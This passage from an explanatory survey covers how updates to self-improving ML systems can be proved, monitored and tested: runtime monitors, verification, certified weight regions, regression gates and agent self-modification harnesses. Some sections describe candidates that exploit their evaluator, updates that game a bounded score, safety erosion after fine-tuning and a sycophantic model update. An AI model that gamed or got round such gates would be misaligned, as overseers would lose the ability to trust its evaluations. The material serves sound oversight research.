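Jiang and colleagues argue that agents often make quick changes without finding the cause of a failure. For example, an agent might supply the model with 20 lemmas (results it can use in its proof), cut the number to 15 when the text becomes too long, and then raise it again when a needed lemma is missing. The cause may be that the search ranks useful lemmas too low. The new method, SO-RSI, looks for failures that return, edits that reverse earlier ones and results that contradict the agent's predictions. It then tests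 a possible explanation with a small experiment, such as checking where the missing lemma ranked in the search results, and keeps the findings for later rounds.

The researchers compared the methods on 48 Lean problems and 46 Verus problems that had played no part in guiding the revisions. These are the average pass rates over three runs of 24 hours:

| Workflow | Lean proofs | Verus programs |
|---|---|---|
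| Starting version | 29.4% | 14.8% |
| After ordinary revision | 49.4% | 33.4% |
| After revision with SO-RSI | 71.2% | 59.2% |

SO-RSI's advantage is much larger than the variation between runs, although Jiang and colleagues used only one model to revise the workflows and tested only two kinds of task. The diagnostic experiments seem to matter most for Verus, where the pass rate was only 33.0% without them. Both methods regressed temporarily before reaching these results. The researchers measured these regressions by saving intermediate versions and testing them on the held-out problems afterwards, so the agents never saw the scores.

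### Rules for a learned component

Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a good answer to a customer, or for the pixel patterns that show a pedestrian. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes this lack of a well-defined specification as an obstacle to formal safety guarantees and presents monitors as a promising alternative. A monitor can check a few precise rules about the model's inputs and outputs, which is easier than proving anything about its weights.

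Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe a framework called FAME that generates monitors from such rules. Engineers write each rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for measurements that change over time. For example:

G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8))

G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some moment in the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever the model reports a pedestrian less than 30 metres away, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. FAME turns this rule into a small program that reads the model's outputs as they arrive and raises an alarm when they violate the rule.

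Yang and Wang tested a related rule on an object detector in a driving simulator. For any object it classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, the detector's confidence score had to be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In one scenario, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian, and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. Three low frames break the rule if the pedestrian has been in the zone for fewer than 30 frames. In this case the monitor raised an alarm, although the detector had shown no sign of trouble.

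The experiment had 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. The monitor gave no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios, but after only 100 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The detection rate is based on only 31 failures, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%.

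The monitor's detection rate of 29 out of 31 mainly confirms that it applies its rule correctly. Yang and Wang write that they measured the detector's reliability by logging every case in which its output broke the rule, and the monitor checks that same rule. The rate therefore provides little information about dangerous mistakes that the rule doesn't cover.

The two misses were mistakes of that kind. The detector confidently classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects the detector had classified as pedestrians, so it had nothing to check, much like the condition satisfied by the empty list. Yang and Wang propose a further rule, that the detector must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this because it has the correct label for every object. A car on the road has no such labels, so the rule would help engineers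 test the detector but could not work as a live monitor without another source for them.

The experiment used one detector and did not update it. After an update, the monitor could apply the same rule to the new version, but the rule depends on the model's own confidence scores. If retraining made the detector more confident overall, it could break the rule less often without recognising pedestrians any better.

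The support company could use a similar rule for refunds, such as forbidding them on orders more than 30 days old. If the system issues refunds by filling in a form, a program can check each form against the company's records and block any that break the rule. The program could not reliably check promises made in ordinary prose. Suppose 100 of the 700 wrong answers that the bad update adds each day are forbidden refunds. The rule would turn those 100 into errors on the first day, while the other 600 would remain silent. If a later update made the system refuse every refund, the system would still satisfy the rule, so the company would need a second rule requiring a refund for every eligible customer who asks for one.

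## What can and cannot be proved about an update

A company that updates its system every night would like to prove that each new version is better than the one it replaces, or at least that it keeps some property the old version had. Researchers can prove such things for small networks and narrow properties. For programs in general, a theorem shows that no automatic check can always tell improvements from other changes.

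### Proving that a rewrite is useful

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the most ambitious design, the Gödel machine. This program can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

One part of the program deals with the outside world, as the support system deals with customers. Another part searches for rewrites and proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Before a rewrite can run, the search must produce a proof that

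expected utility of switching to the rewrite now > expected utility of keeping the present code and searching on.

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so the proof has to show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another.

Some proofs of this kind are short. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one subroutine in the proof search, which clearly saves more time over the machine's life than it takes to make. It is much harder to prove that a retrained language model gives better answers. The support system would need axioms about what customers will ask and which answers are right, and nobody can write that specification completely. With a bad axiom, such as one stating that every customer who stops writing is satisfied, the system could also validly prove that a more persuasive but less accurate model is useful.

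Even with good axioms, the machine would miss some improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore any rewrite whose value it cannot prove. It may also run out of time. Schmidhuber's search method divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones more. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. The machine may replace this method with a faster one, but only after proving that the replacement is useful.

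### Reusing an old proof

It is easier to prove that the candidate still has one particular property. For small neural networks, programs called verifiers can do this for infinitely many inputs at once. Given a picture of a 7, a verifier might prove that the network still classifies it as a 7 after any change of up to 2% in each pixel's brightness. If the property fails, a complete verifier finds an input that breaks it, so a regression in that property produces an error.

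Many of these networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The verifier calculates a rough lower limit on the network's margin, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a wrong one. If the limit is above zero, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks a unit and treats its positive and negative cases separately, which makes each calculation more precise. It keeps splitting until it has settled every case. A network with 300 units could in theory require 2³⁰⁰ cases, so the choice of which units to split strongly affects how long the proof takes.

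*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to reuse these choices after an update. Its program, IVAN, saves the splits from the incumbent's proof, removes those that helped little and tries the rest on the candidate. IVAN recalculates every limit with the new weights, so reusing an unsuitable proof can waste time but cannot make a false property pass. In a small worked example, reuse cuts the number of calculations from nine to three.

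The researchers tested networks with between 300 and 9,508 units. When they rounded the weights of networks that recognise digits and objects, IVAN verified the new versions 2.4 times as fast, on average, as a verifier that started afresh. The advantage shrinks as the update grows. With a random change of 2% to every weight, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast, and with a change of 10% it was slower than a fresh start on four of five networks. Ugare and colleagues consider even the 2% change larger overall than the change from ordinary fine-tuning. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same limit for a related method, in which many of the old results no longer apply after a large change.

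Later work does not necessarily help with updates. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times from reusing results between related questions about one network, but the technique does not carry results over from an incumbent network to a candidate. The networks in these experiments are also tiny compared with a language model with billions of weights.

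### A region of safe weights

A verifier has to examine every new candidate. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates in advance a region around the incumbent's weights in which every version meets a requirement, and then keeps later updates inside it. This could suit a system that changes its weights after every request and leaves no time for testing.

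In their experiments, the requirement concerns accuracy on an earlier task. If δ is the highest acceptable error rate, a region T is safe when

for every set of weights θ′ in T, the expected error rate of θ′ on the earlier task is at most δ.

The condition does not depend on the new data or the training method, so the guarantee holds even if the new data are wrong or malicious, but it doesn't ensure that the model learns anything new. A region that contains only the incumbent is safe but allows no updates, so the researchers look for a large region.

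Proof methods mostly use a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each weight. They find the worst case inside the box by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny model chooses between "refund" and "no refund", and for one request the scores are 2a and 2b, with weights a = 1.5 and b = 1.0. "Refund" is right, and it wins 3 to 2. If each weight may move by 0.2, the score for "refund" is at least 2.6 and the score for "no refund" is at most 2.4, so every model in the box answers this request correctly. If each weight may move by 0.3, the ranges overlap and a correct answer is no longer guaranteed.

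A program enlarges the box step by step, with a penalty that grows when the worst-case error exceeds δ. The researchers save several boxes during the search, because most of the room in the largest ones tends to go to weights that hardly affect the answers. The search uses a smooth substitute for accuracy, so the researchers certify each saved box at the end by calculating its actual worst-case accuracy.

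Keeping an update inside the box is then easy. If training moves a weight past its limit, the program sets it to the limit. In the example with a margin of 0.2, if training lowered a to 1.1, the program would set it to 1.3. When the model learns several tasks in turn, each task has its own box, and the weights have to stay where all the boxes overlap.

The certificate also has to allow for chance, because it is based on a sample of questions. With N random questions and a probability β of a wrong certificate, the worst-case error on the sample must be no higher than

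δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

Suppose the support company wants to guarantee 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. With 1,000 questions, every version in the box must get at least 93.9% of the sample right. The current version gets about 92%, so the company could not certify even that one. With 10,000 questions, the threshold falls to 91.2%, which leaves a little room for updates. The formula holds strictly only if the questions were not used to train the model or choose the box.

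Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified all the weights of only one kind of network, a small handwritten-digit recogniser with two convolutional layers and a final dense layer. With ResNet18, a larger image model, they certified and updated only the last part. With language models, they froze the model and trained a single layer to classify its embeddings, the lists of numbers it converts text into. They write that the method can in principle accommodate models of any size. But the ranges widen with each layer, so in a deep network the early layers may get almost no room to change.

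Keeping updates inside the box can severely reduce accuracy. In one experiment, the digit network learned one pair of digits and then had to learn a second pair without leaving the box. Its average accuracy on the second pair was 20%. When the researchers used examples of the second pair to decide where the box should leave room, and froze 82.5% of the weights, accuracy rose to 73%. Without those examples, the best average was 39%. A company rarely knows what its system will have to learn next, so its results may be closer to the lower figures. In hate speech classification, keeping updates to the single layer inside its box reduced accuracy on the new data slightly or not at all.

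The guarantee also applies only to an average. A floor of 90% would let the support system lose two percentage points, and all the lost answers could be about the same product. The box may also preserve outdated answers. If the company shortens its refund period, a box based on last year's correct answers could prevent the system from learning the new rule. The company would then have to calculate another box from corrected examples.

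### An unchanged file

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, prove that an update leaves the released file unchanged. Companies often store a model's weights in compressed form. In a 4-bit file, each weight has one of 16 codes, and a scale shared by a block of weights turns the code into a number. Many values round to the same code. If neighbouring codes stand for 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, any weight between 0.3 and 0.5 becomes 0.4. Liu and colleagues call this interval the weight's cell.

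Their main method adds a correction to each stored weight, using a formula that cannot move the weight out of its cell. The corrections go in a separate file, so the system might run with a weight of 0.47 where the released file has 0.4. Their Proposition 1 shows that rounding the updated weights again with the original scales gives exactly the original codes, provided every weight stays inside its cell and at least 1% of the cell's width from either end. The researchers checked this by comparing the codes of up to 24 billion weights, and the only exceptions they report are a single weight in each of two long sequences of updates.

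This is useful when an update goes wrong, because the operator can delete the corrections and be sure of recovering the model tested before release. But customers receive answers from the corrected model, which Liu and colleagues say computes a different function. They do not claim that the original tests apply to it.

The researchers' own results show how much a model's behaviour can change. The updates taught ten models between 83% and 99% of a collection of facts, so their behaviour must have changed. In one series, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8.2 points after the first update, although every code still matched. In another case, training had already gone badly wrong when the researchers moved each weight to the nearest point inside its cell. The resulting model met the condition of Proposition 1 but had a perplexity of 2.1 million. Perplexity measures how poorly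 a model predicts text. By comparison, one of the released models scored 11 and 29 on two ordinary sets of text.

Repeated updates can also use up the room inside the cells. In four sequences with a fairly small model, each update left between 78% and 85% of the room that remained before it. At 80%, about 11% would be left after ten updates. The system gradually loses its ability to learn while the codes continue to match, so the failure is silent if the company checks only the codes. Rounding the weights to new codes restores the room but creates a new file, which the company has to test again.

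### A candidate that every gate misjudges

None of these methods determines whether an update is an improvement overall. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic gate could. They treat the incumbent p, the candidate q and the gate V as programs. V must always finish and either accept or reject q. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

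Theorem 1 states that no gate can be both, even when the score is very simple. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let the incumbent p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. The candidate q does the following:

1. Run the gate V on the pair p and q.
2. If V accepts q, output 0.
3. If V rejects q, output 1.

To do this, q needs access to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists. Since the gate always finishes, q finishes too, and there are only two cases:

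| Gate's verdict on q | Output of q | Does q improve on p? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | No | The gate is not sound |
| Reject | 1 | Yes | The gate is not complete |

q always gives the same output, both during the test and afterwards. It runs a copy of the gate to work out the verdict, then does whatever makes that verdict wrong.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, from 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program that always finishes can correctly decide it for every program. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is such a property. In the view of Moser and colleagues, Theorem 1 adds an explicit candidate that exploits its evaluator, although one standard proof of Rice's theorem builds much the same program.

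In Theorem 2, the gate has an easier task than judging every candidate. It only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if the list contains any, and it may read the code that generates the list. This is also impossible, because the list can contain a program that reacts to the gate's choice. A gate that makes random choices fails too, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time on each pair. Keeping the gate's code secret would make it hard for anyone to write q, but q would still exist.

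### What a gate can still guarantee

A gate can have either guarantee without the other, since rejecting every candidate makes it sound and accepting every candidate makes it complete. A more useful gate accepts a candidate only with a valid proof that it is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. This gate is sound if its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. For example, proving that a candidate beats an incumbent that runs forever requires proving that the incumbent never stops, and no fixed set of axioms is enough for every such case. A company may accept this caution if the incumbent works well and its environment is stable. The caution suits the support system less well, because that system falls behind whenever the company changes its products or rules.

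Limiting how long the evaluation runs restores both guarantees, but for a narrower score. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The gate can then run the incumbent and the candidate for T steps each and compare the results. In Theorem 3, Moser and colleagues extend this to a search through a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each one.

The awkward candidate causes no contradiction here. It would have to run the whole gate before giving any output, which takes more than T steps, so the candidate's bounded score is 0 and the gate is right to reject it. The gate's guarantee covers only the bounded score, though. If q continued past the limit, it would eventually output 1, so the gate has missed an improvement by the original score.

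Nor does that guarantee prevent a gradual decline over many updates. Proposition 2 gives a series of programs in which every update raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. Suppose the support system's gate uses six test requests and counts an answer only if it is correct and arrives within ten seconds. The company would in fact be happy with a correct answer after a minute. Four successive versions might perform like this:

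| Version | Correct within 10 seconds (bounded score) | Correct, but later | Wrong | Correct in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow correct answer fast and another slow correct answer wrong. The gate accepts all three updates, and each acceptance is correct by the gate's own score. After the third update, the system answers half as many requests correctly as it did at the start. The construction requires no self-reference or any attempt to deceive the gate.

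Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional evaluation with a larger time budget. With a limit of one minute, version 1 would score 5 against the incumbent's 6, and the gate would reject it. The longer limit works because the company knows that the gate ignores slow answers, but it would not reveal a loss on a subject that none of the six requests covers.

### How far the theorems apply to real gates

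Theorem 1 concerns programs that can run for any length of time and can contain a copy of the gate. The support system's nightly update only changes the weights of a fixed network. If the company limits the length of requests and answers, the network always finishes, and it cannot run the gate inside itself. In principle, someone could check its answer to every possible request. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible requests of 50 tokens, and somebody would still have to define a correct answer to each. The company's problem is therefore the number of answers to check and the need to define correct ones, not undecidability. Schmidhuber replied similarly to Rice's theorem, arguing that its infinite domains matter little to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

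A system that rewrites its own code and uses tools comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions, but its operators normally limit its time and computing power too. Moser and colleagues place today's automated research systems in the bounded setting of Theorem 3.

The candidate in Theorem 1 is also an odd model of cheating. It performs well only if the gate rejects it, so it is of little use to anyone who wants an update accepted. A more likely problem is an update that scores higher than it should on an imperfect test, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did. Proposition 2 is therefore more relevant to ordinary gates than Theorem 1.

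Theorem 1 implies that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, whatever code the system may write, so a vendor's claim to offer one is false and needs no testing. The theorems do not cover gates that consult a person, because those gates are not fully automatic. The person may still misjudge a candidate, however, and cannot read 10,000 answers a day.

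## Testing an update before it is released

A company that cannot prove anything useful about an update can still test it on a sample of requests. The support company could do this every night in four steps:

1. Keep a fixed set of cases with known correct answers. The set should include protected cases, which the incumbent handles correctly and an update must not spoil.
2. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same cases.
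3. Count fixes (wrong before, right now) and breakages (right before, wrong now) separately.
4. Accept or reject the candidate by a rule that the company set before seeing the results.

The rule for deciding whether to release an update has to be set before the test results come in, because people easily find reasons to excuse a bad result. OpenAI weighed its testers' unease about a GPT-4o update against good A/B test results and released the update, which flattered users.

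### Breakages that an average hides

Suppose a new version of the support system fixes 5% of answers and breaks another 5%. A day's 10,000 requests then divide as follows:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 8,700 | 500 |
| Incumbent wrong | 500 | 300 |

Both versions answer 9,200 requests correctly, so accuracy stays at 92%. But 500 customers a day now get a wrong answer where the old version would have given a right one, and these new errors make up most of the 800. The 500 fixes may not make up for this, because staff may already know about the old errors and have posted corrections on the help page, while nobody is prepared for the new ones.

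An update can also damage something that the score doesn't measure. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) took a language model trained to refuse harmful requests and trained it further on 5,000 school maths problems. Nothing in the new data was harmful, but the model then gave unsafe responses to 66% of harmful requests. Mixing 250 stored safety examples into the maths training reduced this to 0.5%. The model trained with the safety examples solved 22.0% of the problems in a maths test, and the model trained without them solved 24.8%, so a gate that compared only maths scores would have selected the unsafe model.

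### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the company wants to catch a drop from 92% to 90%, which means 200 more wrong answers a day. It accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a candidate that is just as good as the incumbent, and it wants an 80% chance of rejecting one that is really two points worse. If it tests the two versions on separate random samples, each version needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

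cases. Here p₁ = 0.92 and p₂ = 0.90 are the two accuracies. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and stand for the 5% and the 80%. The result is 6.18 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 2,530 cases for each version.

Much of that effort goes into overcoming differences between the samples, because one of them may happen to contain harder questions. If both versions answer the same questions, this problem disappears. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that only the cases on which the versions disagree help to show which is better. Let b be the share of cases that the update breaks and c the share it fixes. Their formula for the test's power then gives

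n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (b + c) / (b − c)².

If the update breaks 3% of answers and fixes 1%, the company needs 6.18 × 0.04 / 0.0004, or about 620 shared cases. Staff would have to check 1,240 answers instead of 5,060. The saving depends on how often the versions disagree, as these examples of the same two-point drop show:

| Broken | Fixed | Shared cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 310 |
| 3% | 1% | 620 |
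| 5% | 3% | 1,240 |
| 9.2% | 7.2% | 2,530 |

In the last row, the two versions make their mistakes independently, so testing them on the same cases has no advantage. A nightly update usually changes far fewer answers than in that row, and the company can use earlier updates to estimate how many.

Kübler and colleagues decide by treating each disagreement as a coin toss, equally likely to be a fix or a breakage if the two versions are equally good. Suppose the 620 cases produce 19 breakages and 6 fixes. Equally good versions would produce 19 or more breakages in 25 disagreements only 0.7% of the time, so the company rejects the candidate. It would also reject the candidate if 18 of the 25 were breakages, but not if fewer were. Because breakages come in whole numbers, this exact test is slightly less sensitive than the formula assumes, and the company would need roughly 10% more cases to keep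 its 80% chance.

A candidate that passes this test may still be worse. The test assumes that the candidate is good until the evidence shows otherwise, so a company with only 20 cases would accept almost everything. The opposite rule assumes that the candidate is at least two points worse and accepts it only if the evidence rules this out. That takes about the same 620 cases if the versions disagree on 4% of them, but it divides the risks differently:

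| | Reject only a demonstrated loss | Accept only if a two-point loss is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a candidate two points worse | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of rejecting an equally good candidate | 5% | 20% |

The second rule suits a system that updates itself every night. Rejecting a good candidate usually delays the improvement by a day, but if a bad one is accepted, it may become the starting point for the next update.

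Neither rule reliably stops the update that fixes 5% and breaks 5%, because b − c is zero. The company needs a separate limit on breakages.

### Breakages that happen by chance

A limit of zero is too strict because language models can give different answers to the same question, even when the operator has turned off deliberate randomness. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That small difference can change a word and then the rest of the answer.

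Kübler and colleagues measured the effect on 25,282 benchmark questions. They reran one model in four ways: with nothing changed, with different serving software, on a single chip, and on another type of chip. None of these should affect the model's ability. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores still flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the test correctly found no loss of accuracy in any of the four cases.

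They also tested compressed versions of the model. One version, with its weights and calculations compressed to 8-bit numbers, flipped 8.7% of the scores, with about as many fixes as breakages. Another, with its working memory compressed, flipped 9.0%, with about 1,240 breakages and 1,040 fixes. That is a loss of 0.79 points, and chance would produce a loss at least that large less than once in 50,000 tests. The number of flips alone would not have distinguished the two versions.

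The researchers also claim that the method can confidently detect a loss of 0.3 points, which seems too strong. The smallest probability of such a result by chance was 2.5%, and they flag a model if any of three tests gives a probability below 5%. They calculate that this procedure could raise a false alarm up to 15% of the time.

The three tests suit different kinds of damage. The first adds up the breakages and fixes from all benchmarks, and works best when an update does a little harm everywhere. The second finds the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss, and the third combines the evidence from each benchmark. The support company could use these tests by treating each product's cases as a benchmark. An update that ruined the answers about one small product might hardly affect the total, but the second test could still detect it.

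To set its limit on breakages, the company can run the incumbent twice and count how many answers break by chance. Suppose about 6 of the 620 do, or 1%. If the company rejects any candidate with more than 12 breakages, chance alone will cause a rejection on only about one night in a hundred. An update that breaks 5% of answers will produce about 31 breakages and almost never pass. Where a single mistake would be serious, such as promising an illegal refund, the company can rerun any case that breaks and reject the candidate if it breaks again.

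Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing cases that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions with some randomness turned on, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. Leaving these out nearly halved the test, but the remaining questions still included 86% of the flips caused by one form of compression and 89% of those caused by another. This works well for compression, which affects a model much like random noise, but retraining can change an answer that was previously quite stable, for instance by teaching the model a wrong refund rule. The cases that the incumbent always gets right are also the ones that customers rely on, so the company should keep a good number of them.

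### Gates for systems that rewrite their own instructions

An agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps) can change its future behaviour by adding rules to its instructions. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on such rules. When the agent's scores stall or fall, the agent studies the failure and writes a rule intended to prevent a repeat. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, decides whether to keep the rule.

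Where possible, the program replays up to three earlier failures of the same kind and up to two protected cases with the new rule in force. It scores each one from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as whether the agent completed the task and used its tools correctly. It keeps the rule if both of these conditions hold:

- The measure that the rule should improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failure case.
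- No measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed case.

Improvement in one place cannot make up for harm in another. The second condition also applies to the failure cases, so a rule that helps an agent finish a task but makes it choose the wrong tools can still fail the test.

The researchers tried the harness with four models on three collections of tasks, in 16 runs. Based on replay, 420 rules were accepted and 383 were rejected. Of the rejected rules, 211 fixed their target but harmed a protected case, and the other 172 did not help. So a third of the 631 rules that improved their target also caused measurable harm elsewhere. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 631.

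The figure of 211 could be too high or too low. Some of these rules may have been harmless, because the agents behave somewhat randomly and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same result. But two protected cases can also miss harmful rules. If a rule breaks 5% of the tasks that used to work, two random protected cases will reveal the damage only about 10% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it would require 59 cases. Replaying that many would be expensive, and the harness already made the runs cost 1.72 times as much and take between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

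On one collection, replay was impractical because it required rebuilding the whole computing environment. Instead, the harness activated each rule and monitored the next three sessions for the same failure. It had no protected cases to check, and it rejected no rules in four runs.

The agents with the harness scored higher on average than those without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. The experiment did not include agents that kept every rule they wrote, so it cannot separate the benefit of the gate from that of the rules.

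Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, studied a similar process in which one model edits the instructions, tools and workflow of a second model, which then tries to repair faults in real software projects. Over 18 runs, the edits fixed 148 tasks in the validation set and broke 134. These figures count only changes that recurred when the researchers repeated the test, and half of all the changes did not. Chance alone could produce a surplus of 14 fixes among 282 lasting changes. The typical edit did about as much harm as good, although the final systems could still be better than the original because the researchers chose the best round of each run.

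Wang and colleagues let the editing model try out a draft before submitting it. A task counted as fixed only if it passed twice. If an unrepaired task passes by luck 30% of the time, requiring two passes reduces that to 9%. When the editing model's own instructions stayed the same, it nearly always tested drafts on failing tasks, which cannot show whether a draft breaks anything. Only 2 of its 89 trials included a task that already worked, compared with 34 of 81 for models that could revise their own working methods.

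### Small losses that add up

Even a gate that measures the right thing, unlike the one in Moser and colleagues' series of updates, can let accuracy decline if it tolerates a small loss each time. Suppose the support company accepts any candidate that keeps at least 95% of the incumbent's correct answers. If every update uses the full allowance, the share left after ten updates is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

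Accuracy has fallen from 92% to 55%, although each version passed its comparison with the one before.

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) because the US Food and Drug Administration was considering whether to let medical software update itself under a plan agreed in advance. Researchers who test drugs call the problem "bio-creep". A new drug may win approval if it is not much worse than an existing one, then become the standard for the next drug, and so on.

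One example is a program that diagnoses a disease. It is scored on the share of sick patients it identifies and the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if neither score falls by more than 5 points and at least one rises. In one simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that fell alternated between versions. Each update satisfies the rule, but after two updates both scores are 1.25 points lower. After twenty, they would be 12.5 points lower.

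Comparing each candidate with the latest approved version consistently led to this decline. Comparing it with the original version keeps scores from falling far below their starting point, but allows the program to lose everything it has gained since. If accuracy has risen from 80% to 92%, a candidate with 78% is still within 5 points of the original. In a second simulation, where candidates first improved and then alternately got worse and better, comparing them with the original did about as badly as approving every candidate.

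Feng and colleagues therefore require a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Their procedure starts with the oldest version and stops at the first comparison that the candidate fails. It also limits the total risk of wrongly approving updates over repeated tests. If a company tests 100 bad updates and has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each, it will approve about five. In the simulations, the researchers allowed an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 steps. That is about 1.3% per update if divided equally, so each candidate needs stronger evidence than it would in a single test at 5%.

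The extra caution can lower average performance. In the second simulation, comparing each update with the latest version did best on average, because this looser test approved real improvements more readily. That comparison is a reasonable choice if most updates are good and a temporary decline does little harm.

The guarantee also assumes that the patients and the data stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) tries to remove this limit. If its refund rules changed, the support company would have to correct the affected cases and rerun the saved versions on them.

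The requirement to refuse harmful requests is more stable, so it makes more sense to compare an updated model with the original on this. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a chat model on medicine, then law, then programming. They rated its safety with a combined score for refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and avoiding bias. With ordinary training, this score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6.

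SafeAnchor restricts the training to changes that should have little effect on safety, and it checks the result after each subject. It counts how many of 200 harmful requests the model refuses. If the refusal rate s after an update falls below

0.95 × s₀,

where s₀ is the original model's rate, SafeAnchor gives the model extra safety training. The floor stays in the same place however many updates follow, so the 5% losses cannot multiply as they did for the support company.

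The final safety score was 85.2, or 93% of the original. In a longer test with five subjects, it was 81.6, or 89%. A combined score can fall below 95% because the check counts only refusals and would not detect a drop in truthfulness. Most of the protection came from the restrictions on training. Adding the check and the extra safety training raised the score by only 1.5 points.

A sample of 200 requests is also rather small for this purpose. Suppose the original model refuses 90% of harmful requests. The standard error of its measured rate, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

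√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. About 95 samples in 100 would give a rate between 86% and 94%. The floor is 85.5%, or 171 refusals, so the whole allowance of 4.5 points is hardly larger than the sampling error. A model whose true refusal rate had fallen to 84% would still pass nearly a third of the time. Halving the standard error would take 800 requests.

Using the same 200 requests each time makes the comparison with the original more precise, for the reason Kübler and colleagues give. But if the sample contains no requests about forged prescriptions, for example, every check will miss failures on that topic.

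### Why a test set wears out

Each use of a test reveals something about its cases, so repeatedly choosing updates by their score on the same test can inflate that score. Suppose the support company's training program produces 20 candidates a night, all as good as the current version, and each differs from it on 4% of answers. On a test of 620 cases, a candidate's measured accuracy will typically differ from the current version's by about 0.8 points through luck. The best of the 20 will appear about 1.5 points better. If the program keeps that candidate and repeats the process with the same cases, the test score will keep rising while customers notice no improvement.

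The same thing happens when a program keeps resubmitting a rejected update with small changes. A test with 80% power accepts a bad candidate 20% of the time. If the results for five bad versions were independent, at least one would pass 67% of the time. Versions of the same update tend to fail on the same cases, so the true figure may be lower at first, but it can rise if the program learns which changes help an update pass.

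*A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) describes two traditional remedies, using each test set only once or hiding the results completely from the developer. Both are awkward for nightly updates. If checking a case takes two minutes, preparing 620 new ones takes more than 20 hours. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) presents a system for this situation. Developers write down the condition a new model must meet, and the system tests whether the model meets it, with a stated statistical guarantee, while trying to limit how many cases people have to label.

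How quickly a test set wears out depends partly on how much the developer learns from each result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) bases its guarantees partly on how briefly one can describe everything that the test has revealed. If the company announces only "pass" or "fail", 30 tests can produce about a billion different sequences of results. Each sequence might lead the training program to a different candidate, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. The safety margin used to certify a box of weights, with N cases and an error probability β, therefore grows with the number of tests H to

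√((H × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N)

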